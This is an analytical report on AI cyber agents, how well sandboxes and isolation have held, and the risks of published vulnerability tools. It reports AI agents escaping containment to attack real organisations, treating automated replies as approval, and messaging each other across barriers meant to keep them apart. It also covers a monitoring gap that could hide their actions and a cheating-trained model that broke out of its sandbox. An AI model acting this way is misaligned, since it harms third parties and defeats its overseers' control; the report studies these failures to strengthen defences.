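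The lack of defenders in AISI's ranges is a more serious gap. Astra's browser and kernel exploits don't fill it, because they defeated protections built into software, while a security team also notices unusual activity, cuts off machines and changes passwords. The gap weakens claims about attacks on well-defended organisations until someone publishes a test with active defenders, but it doesn't affect the evidence that models can find and exploit flaws in hardened software.

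Models can also score points by cheating. In July, AISI reported finding this in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut to the answer may appear better at hacking than it is, although some shortcuts also require hacking skill. In ExploitGym, OpenAI used another AI agent to check that each exploit relied on the intended flaw, and kept the machines offline to make cheating harder. These measures reduce the problem, but the checking agent can make mistakes.

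Finally, companies choose which results to publish. OpenAI mentions "several" long experiments on real targets but describes only those on the browser and the kernel, and does not report how many attempts failed. It did publish some unflattering results, including Irregular's failures on fully hardened targets and its own doubts about the perfect ExploitBench score. One verified success shows that a model can do something at all, but the Critical threshold requires exploits in many systems. Outsiders can't tell whether Astra's two successes were typical without knowing how many targets it attempted.

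## How far isolation has held

A model that can write exploits for a hardened browser may also be able to break out of the machine it runs on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cyber evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), they compromised parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic and AISI soon reported that agents had acted outside the limits of their tests too, though those agents had no barrier to break.

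### What each layer prevents and assumes

A separate machine, or a sandbox on a shared one, keeps the code a system runs from changing anything else. This works only if the software that enforces the separation has no flaw the system can find and use. That is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary program, but these systems are built to find such flaws. In August, OpenAI announced that it now required stronger sandboxes for code its models write and for other software that a model's output might compromise.

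A network allowlist limits where the system can send data and what it can fetch. It works only if someone sets it up correctly and each permitted address serves only its intended purpose, so even a short allowlist can be weak. After the July attack, OpenAI cut back the connections through which its models might reach the internet but kept some for measurements, logging and authentication. It then had agents attack this setup, and they "found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The flaws gave the agents limited forms of internet access.

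Credentials determine what a system can do at the addresses it reaches. Without a password or access key, it may be able to connect to a service but should get no further, unless it finds a key or a way in without one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to keep even the key for the model itself out of the test environment.

A budget limits how much a system can spend and how many things it can try. It works as a safety measure only if an attack costs more than the system's intended work, which is no longer true. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against a hardened simulated network used $168 worth of tokens. DARPA's AIxCC finalists each had $50,000 to spend on models, enough for almost 300 such runs. The models they used could not have carried out this attack,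 and even GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, failed every time.

DARPA kept people out of its final, which makes a test fair but leaves nobody to answer a question or stop a bad decision. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for approval to carry out an attack, and an automatic reply left the decision to the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes treated this reply as permission, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

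Developers may also try to keep agents apart from one another, but this also failed in the Hugging Face case. METR estimated that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

Logging lets people discover what a system has done, though it doesn't prevent anything by itself. It works only if the records are complete, the system can't avoid or alter them, and someone reads them in time. The logs had not captured some of the agents' activity, so METR's investigators had to work without those records. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

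All of these layers depend on correct configuration. Layers multiply the protection only if they fail independently. If three independent layers each failed in one run out of a hundred, all three would fail together in one run out of a million. But a configuration mistake is present in every run until someone notices it, and a single mistake can disable several layers that rely on the same settings.

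Anthropic admitted that its external tests had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. Expert help reduces the risk of a configuration mistake but does not remove it. A US security company helped AISI build the hardened network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the network's security design, but a configuration mistake still gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

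### The record in competitions, companies and evaluations

DARPA gave all seven AIxCC finalists a final score, so it evidently hadn't disqualified any of them by the time it announced the results. This is only weak evidence that every system followed the network rules. DARPA's auditors could have settled minor violations privately with the teams, and the systems' own telemetry had too many gaps to rule them out.

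Even so, serious attempts to get out were probably rare, because breaking into someone else's computer would not have helped a system to score. The main incentive was to commit a milder violation by breaking DARPA's ban on comparing the challenge code with the original project.

The finalists also used weaker models, older than GPT-5.5. In AISI's simulated tests, GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope attack, though its two successors did. This suggests that the 2025 systems would have been unlikely to attack outsiders even if poorly isolated. The evidence is indirect, because AISI gave the models a hacking exercise, while DARPA gave its systems source code to repair.

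Much less is public about the agents that search for vulnerabilities in companies' everyday work. Google describes a technical barrier around its Chrome scanner, and a count of the requests it has blocked would help outsiders judge it. The closest evidence comes from AI developers' other internal work. Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach something outside it. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

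In September, an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had meant the model's environment to be offline.

The most serious known failures of isolation have occurred in cyber evaluations. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests in a third party's environment that had been connected to the internet by mistake. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the access. One model stopped after it determined that it was in a cloud account unrelated to its exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

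AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, though AISI found no evidence that harm resulted.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also refers to a Reuters report of 5 August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing.

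AISI's own follow-up in September used language models to simulate the whole environment, so nothing the tested models did could affect a real system. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

These incidents may be only a small part of the total. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is unclear from either number how many of the agents involved had to get past a barrier.

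### Misconfigured, open and broken boundaries

In the table, a boundary is "misconfigured" if its owner meant it to be closed but left a gap, "open" if the owner allowed access on purpose, and "overcome" if the agents defeated a barrier. The table omits Meta's case because the brief reference to it does not show what kind of boundary the model faced.

| Case | Boundary | How it came to light | What it is mainly evidence about |
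|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | Overcome | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Strength of the barrier |
| Anthropic models and three organisations, disclosed in July | Misconfigured | Anthropic reviewed past tests after OpenAI's disclosure | Checks on the setup; the models' behaviour |
| AISI's exercise, July | Open | AISI's general security monitoring | The models' behaviour |
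| OpenAI research model, September | Misconfigured, with a gap that the model had to find | OpenAI discovered it | Checks on the setup; strength of the barrier |
| AISI's simulations, September | None, because everything was simulated | AISI was testing for it | The models' behaviour |

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* notes that Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, before OpenAI reported anything. A developer that relies on victims to notice intrusions will miss some of them, as the two organisations in Anthropic's case show.

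Only the Hugging Face attack clearly shows agents defeating a barrier meant to contain them. Anthropic stresses that its own models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". This is a fair defence of the company's internal security, but not of the models, which attacked real systems once they had the chance.

The setup may have misled Anthropic's models, however, because they had been told that their environments were simulated and had no internet access. When they saw signs that the systems were real, they may have explained them away. In one case, the exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic is still investigating how much the models understood. It now recommends telling a model what it must not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the environment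 turns out to have internet access.

AISI had not told its agents to avoid real targets, because the instruction had seemed unnecessary with earlier models. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI thinks very hard tasks push models towards breaking rules, but this can't be the full explanation, because some agents broke them even when they had the information they needed.

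Clearer instructions can reduce the number of attempts to attack targets outside the exercise, but they can't block an attempt. In the September simulations, AISI also tried a stricter prompt that limited the exercise to a list of local targets, and GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

### Why "nothing got out" proves little

An escape requires both an attempt and a weakness:

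```
chance of an escape per run = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds
```

A record without escapes does not show how strong a sandbox is, because it also depends on how often the system tries to escape. Suppose one system tries in one run out of 10,000, and its sandbox fails half the time. Another tries in one run out of ten, but its sandbox fails only once in 2,000 attempts. Both have a one-in-20,000 chance of an escape per run, so a thousand runs of either would probably pass without one. If the developer then installs a model that tries every time, the weak sandbox will fail in half of all runs and the strong one in one run out of 2,000.

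The evidence is even weaker when there are few runs. Even if DARPA's auditors had confirmed that none of the seven systems in the final escaped, that result would still be consistent with a 35% chance of escape for each system, at the usual 95% confidence level.

In AISI's July exercise, virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems in all 122 runs, but AISI reports that no agent tried to break out. The agents already had internet access, so they had little reason to try. Such access can therefore make the virtual machines' isolation look stronger than it is. AISI concludes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

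The two parts of the formula need separate tests. An evaluator can measure how often models try by giving them the opportunity in a simulation, as AISI did in September. AISI's main doubt about its results is that Astra may have detected signs of the simulation and behaved differently. A model might attack more freely if the environment seems fake, or less freely if it seems monitored.

AISI's July runs avoided this problem because the internet was real, but it is hard to get a reliable rate from them. Nine of the 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) were bad, compared with one of the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But some agents used material earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent, and most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

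How often a model tries to escape its sandbox also depends on its training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. An unchanged barrier may therefore appear to hold with one version of a model and fail with the next.

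Measuring how often escape attempts succeed requires having the model make them. Anthropic now asks its evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before a test begins, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. OpenAI ran the same kind of test on a larger scale when it attacked its own training environment, and it found weaknesses that it could not have discovered by waiting for an accident.

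This is ordinary vulnerability research aimed at the isolation, and it can also turn up flaws in other people's software. During its exercise, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody knew then that the mistake was a vulnerability, and no new version had come out.

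A failed escape attempt is better evidence that isolation works than no attempt at all. But it shows only what one model could do with the time and tools it had, so developers need to repeat the test whenever they have a stronger model.

### What the developers changed

When Anthropic disclosed its incidents, it halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet. It then paused all external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) confirms that Anthropic also paused some training. This pause affected the riskier reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

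By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed. Anthropic had added a classifier, an automatic filter that detects a model trying to escape or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators must also check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and confirm that the task has a solution. These rules address the mistakes that Anthropic and AISI described, but they depend on many outside organisations applying them properly.

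AISI used to allow internet access by default in its cyber tests but now requires staff to justify it. It is also building monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and finer network controls for its cyber ranges. In July, its agents had been acting out of bounds for up to three days before the security team noticed. The team then stopped everything within an hour.

OpenAI has made the largest changes. After the July attack, it suspended work in its research clusters that let advanced models run code or use tools with internet access, then restored each kind of work separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. To avoid relying on one layer of protection, it added network controls that should prevent a single compromised program from opening a path to the internet.

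In August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. The system aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent working at machine speed can do a lot in that hour. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control does not speed up the decision to give that order.

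None of this prevented the September incident, after which OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Towards the end of that pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace such cases to safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that one for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

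The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend testing every service the model could touch and attacking the sandbox with saved versions of the model being trained. They also recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can change them, and pausing a run automatically if monitoring detects a serious problem. But the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover an agent that a company already uses to search its own code.

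OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using an "offline world" of stored web pages that it built as a substitute. Anthropic doubts that developers can simulate complex web research faithfully offline, and considers it difficult and expensive to isolate training infrastructure. A model trained only on stored pages could be worse at real research, but that risk seems worth taking while OpenAI's own agents can find vulnerabilities in nearly every service it leaves connected.

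In November, OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face attack had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now combines sandboxes, virtual machines and a barrier around the whole cluster with monitoring and alignment training meant to make a model less likely to misbehave. During training, it relies most on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. AISI agrees that sandboxing and monitoring may be necessary, but warns that they could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

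By December, OpenAI was proposing that all companies be required to prove their safeguards are sufficient whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify how this would be enforced. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on how well people can monitor a model, and it places less emphasis on containment. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but says it made this decision independently of any security incidents.

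Outside checks on the repairs are still limited. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had fixed all the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, but by late October neither organisation had verified this. In November, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its models and internal systems. The assignments ITPro describes cover alignment, monitoring and the analysis of models during training, and none is primarily a test of whether the sandbox can contain a model.

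## What leaves the isolated environment

Isolation limits what a vulnerability agent can do while it runs, but its reports and patches are useless until they leave the environment. DARPA also required the AIxCC finalists to publish their systems. Attackers can use the reports, patches and published systems, even if the agent followed every rule while running.

### Vulnerability reports

The AIxCC systems found zero-days in real open-source projects. Kudu Dynamics worked with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a group focused on open-source security, to coordinate disclosure to the maintainers. OSTIF brought in the company Ada Logics to make sure that maintainers received only proven bugs. Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, OSTIF's account of the process, reports that Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues after several rounds of testing. In several cases, the maintainers also received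 a patch that one of the competing systems had written.

Zhang and colleagues list 25 zero-days, and their account also differs from Woeste's on where the flaws were. The six affected projects Woeste names contain only ten of the 25. Most of the other 15 were in PDFBox and Apache POI. POI's maintainers warn users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so they don't treat a crash of that kind as a security problem, which may explain part of the difference.

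Woeste gives no total for how many of the 27 issues the maintainers have fixed. Zhang and colleagues count 12 patches, but the competing systems wrote these during the competition, and they may never have reached the projects' users. Some issues had already disappeared from the code by the time Ada Logics tried to reproduce them. Woeste thinks this probably happened because the teams had sent their fuzzing harnesses to the projects before Ada Logics finished checking, and the harnesses found the same bugs. Sharing a harness can therefore reveal a flaw before it is reported.

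Checking reports is a lot of work for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) estimates that a single report can take hours or days to evaluate, even if the flaw turns out to be harmless. The curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Chin and colleagues. FFmpeg's maintainers complained that Google had sent them reports of valid bugs without patches, which they called "CVE slop".

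Ada Logics' checks protected maintainers from false reports, but they would not help with large numbers of real ones. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), told Infosecurity Magazine that the volume of real reports became the main problem in spring 2026, when much stronger models arrived. Large companies can respond by fixing more vulnerabilities, but small projects can't do so to the same extent. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle's July 2026 update contained 1,449 security fixes, compared with 309 a year earlier.

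Attaching a patch helps, but someone still has to review it, because automatic checks miss many mistakes. Woeste suggests that the systems check each finding against the project's documentation before reporting it. This should remove reports like those of the POI crashes with little extra work, but only if projects write down what they count as a vulnerability.

### Patches that point to the flaw

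Anyone who compares the photo site's code before and after its one-line patch can see that a length check was missing and work out that a false length triggers the flaw. The attack works on every site that hasn't installed the update. Security researchers call a flaw an n-day when the maintainers have fixed it but some users are still exposed.

Finding a flaw from its security patch is easier than looking for a zero-day. The patch narrows the search even more than the code changes in AIxCC did, because the attacker knows the old version contains a flaw, probably close to the changed lines.

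Attackers can also quickly exploit a disclosed flaw. An AI agent from Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven days, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The attackers stole data and installed malicious software.

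The BeyondTrust case shows that a defensive agent's discovery can become useful to attackers within days. It is weak evidence that AI discovery makes the problem worse, since attackers might have moved just as fast if a person had found the flaw. The four days in this case were slower than average, according to figures from an adviser at the security company Recorded Future, quoted in The Business Times, who puts the average time to exploitation at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google treats attacks on AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

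Google's wider data suggests that n-days are becoming more important. Google recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about seven. Zero-days account for about three of those seven, so n-days should account for the other four or so. Google's explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026), is only that attackers may find it easier to use language models on patches than to search for new flaws.

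The increase also doesn't show up in every source. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities showed no rise by late July, although Google's figures run through August, when zero-day attacks jumped to 22. Exploitation is still rare, with Google observing attacks on about one in 431 of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

### An attacker's automated system

In early September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By mid-November, it had found one. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) describes a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet and that hosted several cooperating agents under the name exploit_agent. The agents were connected to both leading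 commercial models and locally run ones.

The agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after security fixes to find the flaw each fix had removed. They then wrote an exploit and launched it at sites still running the old version. Hindustan Times reports that the system worked around the clock and attacked without waiting for approval. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

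The server also held data stolen from victims, so the operator had evidently broken into real systems. The operator may have used other attack scripts found on the server for those break-ins, rather than exploit_agent. A comment in a configuration file described exploit_agent as a "pilot", which suggests it was still experimental. Google's finding is good evidence that someone had automated the whole sequence from patch to attack, but not that the sequence usually succeeded.

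This comes close to OpenAI's example of High capability, which is automated discovery and exploitation of flaws that don't have to be zero-days. The operator also combined models from several sources, and the developers' frameworks don't clearly cover that case.

A less complete example came in August, after the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut, software that offices use to manage printers. Security researchers used AI to build working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, an attacker was hitting hundreds of organisations, probably using AI to write the exploit and choose the targets.

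The tools have weaknesses that defenders can use. Google says they give up stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces, and the models sometimes invent details or even targets. Defenders also lose time to AI-written exploits that don't work. After two flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, were fixed in October, hundreds of these exploits appeared online and security teams had to test them.

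### Why publish fixes anyway

A fix can't protect users until they receive it, and when an open-source project releases one, anyone can read the changed code. The maintainers could avoid mentioning security in the release, but a system that compares versions might still find the flaw, and users would see no reason to install the update quickly.

Keeping the flaw itself secret works only if nobody else finds it, and the AIxCC zero-days suggest that this can't be relied on. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of them, and the maintainers of one project found and patched another in parallel. Independent discoveries should become more common as more people run capable agents on the same popular software.

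The case for publishing fixes is weaker where updates arrive late or not at all. At the AIxCC award ceremony, the deputy health secretary said that installing a patch takes an average of 491 days in the US health sector, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries, CyberScoop reported. Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said that most of the French supermarket systems that failed in a cyberattack in October 2026 were older models that no longer received patches. A published fix can help attackers target such equipment without protecting its owners.

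Withholding fixes to protect users who have not yet updated would expose everyone else, so it is better to shorten the delay before fixes are installed. Automatic updates shorten it for phones and laptops. India's cyber-security agency recommends that organisations fix flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours, where feasible, if attackers are already exploiting them. Maintainers can help by releasing a finished update when they publish the code change, which did not happen with the Brotli flaw.

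### The published systems

In *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, Wheeler (2024) pointed out to a security mailing list that the AIxCC rules contained an "Open-Source Requirement". Four finalists released their systems on the day DARPA announced the results in August 2025, and the other three followed. In *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, ARPA-H, the health research agency that co-sponsored the competition, specifies licences approved by the Open Source Initiative. Such licences let people use software for any purpose, not only defence.

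AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* links to the final versions of all seven finalists' systems, the challenges and the scoring software. It also includes SHERPA, a tool that writes fuzzing harnesses for the places where an attacker controls a program's input. The finalists received ready-made harnesses, so their systems lacked this step. SHERPA could supply it for anyone who uses those systems.

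Andrew Carney, the programme manager, hoped developers would use the technology while writing software, before flaws reached users. To encourage this, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to teams that integrated their systems into real software for critical infrastructure, including hospitals. They announced the money before any team had earned it, so the offer is not evidence that the systems were adopted.

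The systems were still not easy to run after their code was published. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines on Azure and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage. Four teams later published local versions of their systems or instructions for running them locally, but users still had to supply the spending limits and separation that the competition's cloud setup had provided.

Chin and colleagues built the OSS-CRS platform to solve this. A user chooses a project and writes one configuration file, which lists the systems to run and the processors, memory and model budget for each. The platform prepares the systems, compiles the project with its testing tools and starts the search. Systems from different teams can exchange inputs, PoVs and patches. OSS-CRS accepts any project in the OSS-Fuzz format, which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects.

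OSS-CRS keeps each system in its own container and on a separate network. Chin and colleagues present this mainly as a way to stop systems from interfering with one another, for example by competing for the same network port, rather than to protect outsiders. The person running the platform can change the setup.

The table compares the limits in DARPA's final with those on a published copy.

| | DARPA's final | A published copy |
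|---|---|---|
| Network | Organisers' allowlist | The operator decides |
| Models | Organisers had to approve them | The operator decides, within the model providers' own rules |
| Spending | $135,000 per team | The operator's own limit |
| Software to search | Organisers' challenges | Any compatible project |
| Zero-days | Checked and reported to maintainers | The operator decides whether to report them |

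The last row may matter most, because a system in a perfectly sealed environment could still do harm if its operator keeps a zero-day to use in an attack.

So far, the known use of these systems has been defensive. FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance*, the team's own tally, lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the competition, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, up from ten in March 2026. Maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed another eight. 42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten zero-days in other programs.

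The fixes are good evidence that the systems work outside the competition, but weaker evidence of adoption, because the teams that built the systems made all these finds. OpenSSF now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain and has set up a group to help projects use such tools, which may lead more people outside those teams to use them. Zhang and colleagues think the systems also need cheaper versions that run on a single machine, because individual developers can't spend hundreds of dollars on each search.

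### No known misuse, but no way to recall the code

None of these accounts links a published AIxCC system to an attack. Google's November report names five open-source tools that attackers have used or tested (ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI), and none of them came from the competition. This doesn't rule out misuse, because someone who used an AIxCC system to find a zero-day might leave no sign of it in the attack.

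Attackers may have better options than AIxCC systems. The tools on Google's list are designed for testing live networks, whereas an AIxCC system needs source code and a harness, and produces a crash and a patch. Zhang and colleagues argue that the benefits of publishing the designs outweigh the risk of misuse because the systems also repair what they find. Tools built only for attacks don't do this, but an operator can turn the repair step off. A stronger argument for the release is that it probably adds little to what attackers can already do with a 2026 model and a free hacking tool.

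ARTEX shows how little control developers have over a tool once they publish it. Its developer put it on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies and modified versions kept circulating, and in early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. The FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to low-cost Chinese models, partly because those models had no visible guardrails when a request mentioned security testing.

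A model budget is not a reliable limit either, because some attackers run language models on stolen cloud accounts. In several incidents in 2026, the charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day, twice what DARPA allowed each finalist to spend on commercial models in the entire final.
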